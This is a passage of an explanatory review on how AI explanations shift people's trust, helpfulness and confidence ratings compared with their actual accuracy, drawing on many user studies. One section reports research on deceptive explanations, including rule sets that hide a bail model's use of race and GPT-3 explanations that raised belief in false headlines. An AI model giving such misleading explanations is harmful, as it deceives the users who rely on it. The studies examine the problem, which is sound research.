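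### A change of task reverses the preference

In the other online experiment, 183 people saw the same plates but predicted what the AI would decide. They knew the true fat content, so they did not need to judge the food. Researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for the real decision, and they often use it to test whether people understand a model.

Participants rated the same trust item after each block, and this time their ratings were higher with the examples, at 3.55 against 3.40 (p = .02). When asked which AI they trusted more, 58% chose the one with examples. They predicted 64% of the AI's decisions correctly with either explanation, so again the difference in trust did not reflect a difference in performance.

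Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. On another five-point item, participants in the prediction task rated the ingredient lists as more demanding (2.94 against 2.79). People who have to study an explanation may prefer the easier one, while those who only have to judge the food can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. A list that looks demanding may even make the AI seem more competent to them.

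A small third study fits this account. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the examples. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, as the prediction task did. But they also differed from the crowdworkers in education and setting, and none of the three studies measured attention directly. The reversal does show that a trust rating from a prediction task is a poor guide to trust in an AI that helps with decisions.

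### An AI no better than its users

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that earlier experiments had mostly used AIs that were much more accurate than the participants. Anything that persuades people to follow such an AI will make them more accurate, even if it doesn't improve their understanding. The paper's own experiments therefore used questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. The AI was right on 84% of beer and book reviews, which participants classified as positive or negative, and on 65% of reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT).

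Each group had about 100 crowdworkers, who learned after every question whether they had been right. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted text for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT questions. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy. On beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% of the time with highlights for the AI's chosen answer. Explanations of the AI's chosen answer tended to improve accuracy when the AI was right and reduce it when the AI was wrong, although on book reviews they improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong.

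At the end, participants rated their agreement with "AI's assistance (e.g., the information it displayed) helped me solve the task". Those who had seen explanations also rated "AI's explanations in particular helped me solve the task". The table shows the share who found the assistance useful. A researcher, not the AI, produced the explanations in the last column by picking out a convincing phrase in each review or writing short arguments for the LSAT answers. These explanations also covered the second-best answer when the AI was unsure.

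| Task | Confidence only | Human-made explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 57% | 70% |
| Book reviews | 49% | 65% |
| LSAT questions | 45% | 63% |

Bansal and colleagues did not test these differences for significance because they had not planned the analysis. With about 100 people in each group, the average difference of 16 percentage points is roughly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, this was one of the best-rated designs, and most of the other explanations scored only slightly higher than the confidence figure.

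Participants may have been right that the explanations helped them. Among those who mentioned using the explanations, 27% on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews said the highlights let them read faster. An explanation that saves effort is helpful even if it doesn't change the answer, and a general helpfulness item will capture this benefit, which accuracy doesn't measure.

### Apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger set of experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, that varied how much of a model people could see. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula, which used either two or eight features, such as floor space. Some participants could see how much each feature added to the price, while others saw only the prediction. The different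 versions gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who were given a model rated "How confident are you that the model got it right?" for each apartment, on a five-point scale from confident that it was wrong to confident that it was right. The item concerns the model's answer, so it is closer to trust than to decision confidence, and it does not use an agreement scale. Ratings were 0.25 points higher for the visible two-feature model than for the hidden eight-feature model, but participants' own estimates were equally close to the predictions of both models. In a second experiment, with 750 people and lower apartment prices, the difference in confidence was smaller and not significant.

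The last test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Unexpectedly, people who could see the model's formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same pattern in the second and fourth experiments, but it disappeared when they added a message saying that the apartment was unusual. It was also absent from the third experiment, in which participants estimated each price before they saw the model. The numbers probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

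The first experiment resembles the food study because a presentation that raised confidence also made a serious error harder to catch. However, the comparisons do not match exactly, since confidence differed between two particular models, while error detection differed between all the visible models and all the hidden ones.

### Explanations that expose mistakes

The maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues show that explanations can improve decisions. In the first, 340 people looked for the right exit with an AI that suggested the correct one 80% of the time. For half of them, the AI also highlighted a path to the exit it suggested. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

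The highlighted path reduced overreliance and raised accuracy in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but not in the small or medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by how much effort the path saves. Looking for a place where the path crosses a wall takes far less effort than solving a large maze, so people are willing to check, but in a small maze it saves them little. Directions in words, such as "left, up, right", are tedious to follow, and they did not reduce overreliance compared with a suggestion that had no explanation. The easiest explanation to check was a path that turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

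These studies provide more evidence about decisions than about ratings. Participants answered seven-point trust items at the end, but Vasconcelos and colleagues had tried to keep trust from influencing the results. In a fifth study, 76 people instead put a financial value on the explanations. They valued explanations more when the explanations were easy to check and when the maze was hard, the conditions in which explanations had most reduced overreliance. A question about money may therefore detect a real benefit, but nobody has shown that an agreement item would do the same here.

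### Estimates from 2026

Single experiments are usually too small to measure the effect of explanations on accuracy. Haag (2026) combined the results of many experiments in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. All of them measured the share of correct decisions in classification tasks. Across 7,706 participants, adding explanations to AI advice raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval .01 to .16). AI advice with an explanation raised accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help.

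Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 and not significant in those with a low risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference to the effect.

In the beer-review task, the standard deviation of accuracy between people was about five percentage points, so a gain of 0.09 standard deviations would be less than half a percentage point. That is about one extra correct answer for every four people who each judged 50 reviews. An experiment would need about 1,900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

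Haag did not analyse ratings, but the experiments above allow a rough comparison. In the food study, explanations raised trust ratings by about 0.4 standard deviations and helpfulness ratings by about 0.5. In the table from Bansal and colleagues, the differences in perceived usefulness correspond to about 0.4 standard deviations. Explanations thus seem to raise ratings several times as much as they raise accuracy. Part of this gap may come from random error, which is large when accuracy is measured in a short session.

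In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) investigated why explanations do not help more. They had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars cost more than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's answer. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to that answer. The researchers set the AI's accuracy to 50% and gave no feedback. Afterwards, participants answered four seven-point agreement items on each of three measures: perceived transparency, trust in the AI's competence, and how far they held the AI responsible for the outcome.

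Seeing explanations raised perceived transparency (r = .23). Its correlation with trust was .10, which is not significant in a sample of this size. Explanations also did not significantly change how often people switched from a wrong answer to a right one (r = .04) or from a right answer to a wrong one (r = .11).

Matschak and colleagues then fitted a statistical model of the paths from transparency through trust and responsibility to behaviour. In this model, trust predicted switches to wrong answers but not switches to right ones. They conclude that explanations can increase reliance without improving people's ability to tell when the AI is right. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence that trust relates differently to the two kinds of switch is weak. The simple correlations between trust and the two kinds of switch were .26 and .17, and a difference of that size could easily arise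 by chance (p ≈ .25). Participants also gave the ratings after their decisions, so trust may have resulted from following the AI rather than caused it.

### Four combinations

Most of the comparisons above fit into a table with four cells, defined by whether the rating was higher and whether accuracy was higher. For higher accuracy without a higher rating, the example has to come from another study, which Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise. That study tested ways of forcing people to think, such as making them wait before they saw the explanation, and participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

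| | Accuracy higher | Accuracy not higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating higher** | Buçinca and colleagues: any explanation against none | Buçinca and colleagues: ingredient lists against examples in the decision task, and the reverse in the prediction task; Bansal and colleagues: human-made explanations against confidence alone; Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, first experiment: visible simple model against hidden complex one |
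| **Rating not higher** | Forced thinking, as Vasconcelos and colleagues describe it | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, second experiment; Matschak and colleagues, for trust |

A study's position in the table depends on which rating the table uses. The car-price experiment, for example, would move to the cell above if the rating were perceived transparency instead of trust.

The many experiments in the top-right cell are weaker evidence of a conflict between ratings and accuracy than they appear. Suppose every explanation raised ratings by 0.4 standard deviations and accuracy by 0.09. An experiment with 100 people per group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the effect on ratings and less than a 10% chance of detecting the effect on accuracy. Nearly three quarters of such experiments would therefore find higher ratings without a significant gain in accuracy, even though the explanations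 improved both.

A reversal is more informative, because low statistical power is unlikely to produce a significant result in the wrong direction. The clearest case is the food study, where people who saw ingredient lists trusted the AI more and caught fewer of its mistakes, though overall accuracy was about the same with or without the lists.

### When higher trust makes people more accurate

Much of the pattern depends on how much better the AI is than the person. Suppose that there are two possible answers, and that an explanation makes people more willing to adopt the AI's answer whenever it differs from their own. A switch gains a correct answer if the AI is right and the person is wrong, and loses one if it is the other way round. Cases in which both are right or both are wrong do not matter. If the explanation raises the switch rate equally for right and wrong advice, it follows that

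change in accuracy = change in switch rate × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy alone)

In the food study, the AI was right 75% of the time, and people without it were right 46% of the time. An explanation that raised the switch rate by ten percentage points would raise accuracy by 2.9 points, even if nobody learned anything from it. In the beer-review task, where the AI scored 84% and unaided people 82%, the same rise in the switch rate would add only 0.2 points. This may be why having an explanation raised both ratings and accuracy in the food study but only ratings in the beer-review task. With an AI that is right half the time, as in the car-price task, the same explanation would lower the accuracy of anyone who does better than chance.

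If the AI is no more accurate than the person, an explanation improves accuracy only by making people accept right advice more often or wrong advice less often. The highlighted paths in the large mazes did this because people could check them quickly against the maze. The highlights in a beer review show which words influenced the AI, but a reader still has to judge the review to know whether the AI drew the right conclusion from them.

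A general item about trust or helpfulness does not distinguish these two ways of helping, because a participant may agree that "this AI helped me" whether its explanation exposed a mistake or reassured her. Feedback does not necessarily solve the problem, since participants in the review and LSAT tasks learned the correct answer every time and still rated the human-made explanations as more useful than the confidence figure. Researchers have to measure accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, since an average over all decisions can hide a gain on one and a loss on the other.

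### Satisfaction and acceptance as aims

One could reply that explanations have purposes other than accuracy. A person may want to understand a recommendation, or feel more comfortable with it, even if she would have made the same decision without the explanation. If the aim is satisfaction, a rating measures it directly and does not have to predict anything else. The readers who got through their beer reviews faster, for example, had good reason to be pleased. Buçinca and colleagues also consider ratings of trust and preference valuable, as long as researchers measure performance too.

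Acceptance can matter for accuracy too, because a system can only improve people's judgments if they use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people may adopt simple, visible models more readily because they find them appealing. In their first two experiments, people who had any of the models estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately than people who had none, so wider adoption would have helped.

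Haag's estimates give an idea of how much wider use of AI advice could improve accuracy. If AI advice with explanations improves a user's accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations, raising the share of employees who use it from 50% to 60% would improve average accuracy across the workforce by about 0.05 standard deviations. That is more than half of the 0.09 that explanations add for people who already use the AI.

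But this argument requires evidence that explanations increase adoption. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not measure adoption, and Buçinca and colleagues only asked people which AI they preferred. Because trust ratings predict reliance weakly, a researcher interested in adoption should let people choose whether to keep using the system. The argument also requires an AI that is worth adopting. In the car-price experiment, after seeing the AI's advice, participants changed an average of 0.6 wrong answers each to right ones and 1.0 right answers to wrong ones.

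Other purposes call for different tests. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that policymakers may demand a visible model to make sure that a court's decisions do not depend on race, and that a visible model makes errors easier to foresee. They used this advantage when they designed the apartment with three bathrooms. Researchers can also test directly whether people understand a model. Participants who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's prices more accurately than anyone else, and researchers would not have found this benefit by looking only at participants' confidence ratings or their own price estimates.

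## Experiments with empty or misleading explanations

The explanations compared so far all gave participants some information about the AI's answer, so participants may have rated them as helpful because of that information. Some researchers test this by removing the information or making it false while keeping the form of an explanation. If the ratings stay the same, they do not measure the information, at least in that setting.

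The test works only if the missing information would have been useful, which researchers can check by comparing people's decisions with and without it. The study must also be large enough to detect a fall in the ratings. If the ratings do fall, the missing information may not be the cause, because informative texts also tend to be longer.

### Photocopies and salad

The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who asked people at a library's copying machine to let a researcher go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if they were given no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies". Langer and colleagues called this last reason placebic, since it adds no information to the request.

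Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested how placebic explanations, which give no real information, affect trust in AI. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones and ten saw real ones. For example, the placebic text asked for the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account", while the real text described how the app would use them to calculate her calorie needs. Participants then rated several five-point agreement items, including "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations".

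| | Strongly agree | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Placebic explanation | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Real explanation | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |

Empty text produced about three quarters of the 1.7-point gain between the first and last rows. A researcher who compared only those two rows would credit the whole gain to the real explanations, which is why Eiband and colleagues suggest using placebic explanations as a baseline.

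They also conclude that placebic explanations may produce similar trust to real ones. With ten people per group, however, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining difference of 0.4 runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, so real explanations might raise trust by almost a full point more. The real texts were also longer, so any difference might be due to length and not to the information in them. Eight of the ten people who saw placebic explanations agreed that these had made the algorithm more understandable.

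The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. The placebic text gave an empty reason, "since it was calculated by the algorithm", but it also included a meaningful promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

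### Lessons without content

Two later studies checked whether the missing information mattered. In the first, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), crowdworkers practised chess puzzles with an AI assistant and then solved test puzzles alone. Some saw placebic explanations of the recommended moves, such as "This move is the most advantageous". Others saw actionable explanations, which they could use later, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The actionable group scored higher on the test than the placebic group (p = .02), although the researchers first excluded 44% of the test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes.

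Participants then rated their agreement with nine statements on a seven-point scale, three each on satisfaction with the practice, satisfaction with the assistant and the explanatory power of its explanations. None of the three averages differed significantly between groups. But with just over 30 people per group, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.7 standard deviations or larger.

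The second study, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), used the same three kinds of rating with 189 people, who had to choose the best age for fictional Americans to claim their state pension. After each practice case, everyone saw the best age and their own error in years. Two thirds also saw an explanation. A placebic explanation only restated that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits, while an actionable one added that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments. In the test that followed, which had no explanations, the average error was 2.5 years for people who had seen actionable explanations, 3.1 for those who had seen placebic ones and 2.9 for those who had seen none.

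Shymanski and colleagues then ran an equivalence test to check whether the difference was smaller than a chosen margin of half a point. Satisfaction with the assistant passed this test (p = .048), so they report that people found both kinds of explanation equally satisfying. However, two of the three satisfaction items are about enjoyment, such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", and people can enjoy an assistant without learning anything from it.

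The items on explanatory power are closer to perceived helpfulness. One reads "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better". The test statistics imply that actionable explanations scored 0.44 points higher on these items, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.96. This difference was not significant, but the ratings were not shown to be equivalent either. The advantage was about 0.3 standard deviations, half the 0.6 advantage in test performance. The study is good evidence that enjoyment does not reflect how informative an explanation is, but it leaves open whether helpfulness ratings do.

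Participants who made smaller errors also gave higher ratings of explanatory power (r = .32). Shymanski and colleagues take this to mean that the ratings reflect how well people did rather than how good the explanations were. Some people may also have learned more from the explanations and been right to rate them highly. The gap between the two groups can account for only about .04 of the correlation, so most of it comes from differences among people who saw the same kind of explanation. The correlation among those who saw placebic explanations would help to decide between these interpretations. They had little to learn from the text, so a strong correlation in this group would suggest that people credit explanations with successes the explanations did not cause.

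### Explanations that mislead

An explanation can also be detailed but give a false picture of the AI. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model that used race and gender to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or reoffend. Law students had picked these out as the features such a model should most clearly avoid. Lakkaraju and Bastani then explained the model with simpler sets of rules, each of which matched its predictions in at least 97% of cases. Rules can match the model this closely without mentioning race because other features correlated with race can stand in for it.

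Forty-one law students each saw either the model itself or one set of rules, and answered yes or no when asked if they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself, including race and gender | 9% |
| Rules with race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 70% |
| Rules with past jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

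Each row represents only about ten students, but the gap between the upper and lower halves of the table is too large to be due to chance. The students paid close attention to the content, since they looked for race and gender and rejected the model when they found them. They responded sensibly to a misleading description, so this problem differs from that in the placebic studies, where people may not have noticed that anything was missing.

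Language models can write misleading explanations in large numbers. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated whether news headlines were true, on a slider from 1 to 5, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points.

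Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. This comparison may be unfair, because someone who already doubts a false headline can't doubt it much more when an honest AI calls it false. They also had not preregistered this analysis.

The content of the explanation still made some difference. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the reason did not logically support the verdict than when it did. That is about as much as a deceptive explanation added to belief on average. The effect was not significant for true headlines.

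These ratings were of headlines, not the explanations. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) did collect trust ratings in *When AI Persuades*. Over 200 participants reported nearly the same trust after misleading explanations of wrong answers as after honest explanations.

### Longer text, higher confidence

Length alone can make an AI's answer more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, participants estimated the probability that a language model had answered a question correctly. This rating measures confidence in the AI's answer rather than in the participant's own decision.

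In one experiment, 179 people saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o with explanations of three lengths. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 words for short ones. The briefest were a single sentence with no reasoning, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with a single sentence, and most confident in those with long explanations.

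Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination as the chance that a person gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would produce .50. Average discrimination was .54 with long explanations and .57 with single-sentence ones, and the analysis favoured no difference between the two. The extra text therefore raised confidence in both right and wrong answers.

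Participants responded to expressions of doubt, and "I am not sure" lowered their confidence considerably. The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's certainty, so paying attention to it could not help them. When the researchers kept only the answers whose wording matched the model's internal certainty, participants' estimates became better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they rarely knew enough to replace an answer they had reason to doubt.

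### When the raters are language models

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, ran a placebo test of decision confidence on two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, instead of people. The models judged how far off a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use was likely to be, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Mean confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with an explanation of the forecast and 3.90 with an explanation of a different week's forecast. Accuracy was between 45% and 48% in all three conditions.

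Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raises confidence, but their results would also fit a partial effect of content. The difference in confidence between mismatched explanations and no explanation narrowly missed significance (p = .051), and mismatched and matching explanations did not differ significantly either (p = .12).

In another experiment, the researchers corrupted the data behind some forecasts. The models identified 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanations, but only 15% when they did. For ordinary forecasts, explanations raised the share of correct judgements from 95% to 98%. Both results could occur if explanations simply made the models more likely to call any forecast reliable.

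The researchers acknowledge that none of this is direct evidence about people. The placebo test includes 600 judgements, but they come from two language models, and adding more forecasts would not show how human readers respond. A person may skim the text, get tired or wonder what the researcher wants to hear, and nobody has shown that a model's confidence rating changes for the same reasons as a person's. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that the effect would be larger in people, but only a study with people could confirm this. Their results are more directly relevant to researchers who use language models in place of participants. The design would also work well with people, because an explanation of the wrong case is as long and fluent as the right one.

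### What a helpfulness rating may reflect

The presence of an explanation may be enough to raise a helpfulness rating. Similarly, *The illusion of control* (2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) separated presence from quality by pairing good predictions with poor explanations. The presence of explanations increased trust, measured by how people changed their answers, while poor explanations led to larger errors.

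In the chess study, however, people without explanations were no less satisfied than those who got them. Shymanski and colleagues suspect the explanations annoyed people because each one temporarily blurred the rest of the screen. Ease of use can therefore change an explanation's rating, lowering it for an informative explanation or raising it for an empty one.

Reassurance may also influence ratings. A person who has already chosen an answer may welcome any text that supports it, and "This move is the most advantageous" does that as well as a real reason. Expectations may matter too. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, an article from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), describes a placebo effect in which people perform better because they believe an AI is helping. Someone could therefore be right to call an empty explanation helpful while mistakenly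 crediting its content. In the pension study, however, people did no better at the task with placebic explanations than with no explanation.

Politeness towards the researcher should raise ratings equally in randomly assigned groups, but it can still hide a difference by pushing both groups' ratings towards the top of the scale. In the nutrition study, all ten people who saw real explanations agreed or strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, so their ratings had little room to be higher than the placebic group's.

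Researchers can separate several of these influences by choosing the right comparison.

| Comparison | What a difference in ratings would reflect |
|---|---|
| No text and empty text | Presence of an explanation |
| Short empty text and long empty text | Length |
| Empty text and informative text of equal length | Information |
| An explanation of this case and one of another case | Whether the information fits the case |
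| Ratings before and after people learn their own results | Credit for success |

### Whether participants could have known better

One could object that participants can only rate what they can judge. The law students could not discover that the model used race, and most of the people who read GPT-3.5's explanations knew too little about the subject to find a mistake. The objection is weaker for placebic explanations, since anyone can see that "This move is the most advantageous" gives no reason. Even so, each participant in the chess and pension studies saw only one kind of explanation and may not have realised that a better kind was possible. Showing both kinds to the same people would be a fairer test.

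The objection is a defense of the participants, but it doesn't make their ratings more useful. If participants can't tell whether an explanation is informative, a designer can't find out from their ratings.

Giving people more information may help them judge whether an AI answer is correct. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), five groups of 25 participants judged AI answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were correct. The table shows four of the groups.

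| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and the AI's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Only the two-sided arguments lowered the acceptance of wrong answers, but with about 100 wrong answers per group, differences of this size could be due to chance. The one-sided explanations raised the acceptance of right answers more than that of wrong ones, so Palod and colleagues are too harsh in describing them as persuasive but not informative. Participants found the AI's reasoning, in full or in summary, the least helpful for understanding how it had reached its answer. Yet the group that saw the full reasoning and the group that saw two-sided arguments each judged 60% of answers correctly, more than any other group.

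People can also react strongly to a bad explanation when they recognise it as one. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that participants in an image-classification experiment underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest were winners or losers, a question on which many people have their own opinion. Participants who saw bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw none.

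Feedback can make people's trust depend more on how well the AI performs. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), learning the correct outcomes moved people's estimates about 0.3 standard deviations further towards the AI's. Explanations had at most about half that effect, and it was not reliable. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that trust ratings followed the correctness of an AI's plans and that adding explanations made no significant difference.

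It is less clear that feedback makes helpfulness ratings depend on the content of explanations. In the pension study, people saw their error after every case and still reported the same satisfaction with an assistant that taught them nothing. They could not tell from their errors how well they would have done with a different explanation.

Expertise offered little protection in these studies, though in most of them it was measured only by asking people how much they knew. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who rated their own knowledge highly were no better at recognising wrong answers. In the headline study, such participants were even more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. But participants in the headline study rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, and a convincing explanation may have made them feel better informed. The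 bail study suggests that knowledge helps when people can use it to ask questions. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more law students explore different explanations of the same model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of the six was willing to trust the model.

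## Decision by decision: confidence, time and accuracy

Decision confidence is easier to check than trust because participants can rate it after every decision, and each decision is either right or wrong. Researchers can also record how long each decision took. With these records, they can tell, for example, whether an explanation makes people more confident in all their answers or mainly in the right ones.

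### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of success. A person who is 80% sure of each of 100 answers is well calibrated if about 80 of them are right. Discrimination is how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average rating. Someone who marks 80% every time and is right 80% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because she gives right and wrong answers the same rating.

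The participant in the earlier example was right on 15 of her 20 final decisions. Suppose she rated her confidence after each one, from 1 ("no confidence") to 7 ("full confidence"). The last two columns show her ratings converted to probabilities in two possible ways.

| Rating | Decisions | Right | Share right | Probability if 1 means 50% | Probability if 1 means 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 33% |
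| 4 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 83% | 67% |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 83% | 92% | 83% |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 20 | 15 | 75% | 85% | 71% |

To measure her discrimination as Steyvers and colleagues did, we pair each of the 15 right answers with each of the five wrong ones, which makes 75 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 45 pairs, and the two are equal in 16. Counting ties as half gives an area under the curve (AUC) of 53/75, or .71 (chance is .50). The AUC would be the same if she had rated every answer two points lower.

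Her ratings alone cannot establish whether she is well calibrated, because a rating on a seven-point scale is not a probability. If 1 means a pure guess between two answers, it corresponds to 50%, and her average confidence is 85%, ten points above her accuracy. If 1 means no chance of being right, her average confidence is 71%, four points below her accuracy. She could therefore be overconfident or slightly underconfident, and the scale's labels do not specify which conversion to use.

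A common summary has the same problem. The expected calibration error takes the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of decisions:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of decisions at a level × |share right − stated probability|)

For this participant, the error is 10.4 percentage points with the first translation and 4.2 with the second. A researcher who wants to measure calibration should therefore ask for a percentage. With only twenty decisions, the standard error of her AUC is about .13, so she might have no discrimination at all. Researchers have to combine many people's answers to say much about discrimination.

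An experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows why discrimination is valuable. Its 110 participants each received advice from one of five AIs. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time, but the AUC of their confidence ranged from .50 to .99. Participants' accuracy after advice rose with the AUC, from 67% to 78%. The fifth AI was right only 55% of the time, but its AUC was also .99, and people who used it reached 78% as well, apparently because they could tell when to ignore it. A person's own confidence could be just as useful in deciding when to take advice, if it discriminates.

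### How advice and explanations change confidence

AI advice seems to make people slightly more confident in their decisions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 300 crowdworkers made 50 decisions each. Half judged whether defendants would reoffend, and half judged whether people's incomes were above a threshold. In each half, a third worked alone, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and a simple rule explaining it. After each decision, participants rated their confidence from 1 ("No Confidence") to 5 ("Full Confidence") and then learned whether they were right.

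Mean confidence was slightly higher with the AI's prediction than without it, and explanations did not raise it further. The prediction improved accuracy on the income task but not on the defendant task, while the rise in confidence did not differ between the two. People who judged defendants thus seem to have become a little more confident without becoming more accurate.

Within individuals, confidence and accuracy correlated at .48. Alufaisan and colleagues calculated each participant's average accuracy at each confidence level, then correlated these averages with the levels. Averaging removes much of the luck in single decisions. In the example above, the ratings correlate at .97 with the five averages but at only .32 with the 20 separate decisions. Participants could therefore have made many confident mistakes despite the correlation of .48. This correlation is also evidence of discrimination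 rather than calibration, since it would be the same if everyone had rated their confidence one point higher.

Some of the same researchers later used a similar design with explanations written by GPT-4o. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to make 20 decisions each, either about incomes or about whether students would pass a course. A quarter saw only the AI's prediction. The rest also saw an explanation, which the researchers had told GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The confidence item now had seven points, with the same labels at the ends.

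People followed the AI more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw only the prediction (p = .03). Persuasive explanations had a slightly weaker effect, and extremely persuasive ones had little effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. In an unplanned analysis by Marusich and colleagues, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

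Accuracy did not change measurably (p = .44). Higher confidence went with higher accuracy, and the researchers found no evidence that explanations altered this relationship. They call it calibration, although it is closer to discrimination. With 80 people per group, the study could reliably detect only accuracy differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or more. That is about five times the average effect in Haag's meta-analysis, so the study could easily have missed a small gain or loss.

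In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations did raise participants' confidence. Mean confidence was 3.66 when participants decided alone, 3.61 after they saw the AI's prediction and 3.81 after they saw its explanation. Accuracy improved with the prediction but not with the explanation. The test statistics suggest a sample of only about 27 people. The explanation also always came last, so confidence may have risen partly because participants had thought about the case for longer.

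In the same study, each extra point of confidence in the first answer lowered the odds of adopting conflicting advice by 42%, so a participant with a 50% chance of switching would have a 37% chance if she were one point surer. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), greater confidence also went with accepting less advice. This is sensible if people are surer of their correct answers than of their wrong ones, but otherwise they turn down advice when they need it most.

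### One judgement about the whole session

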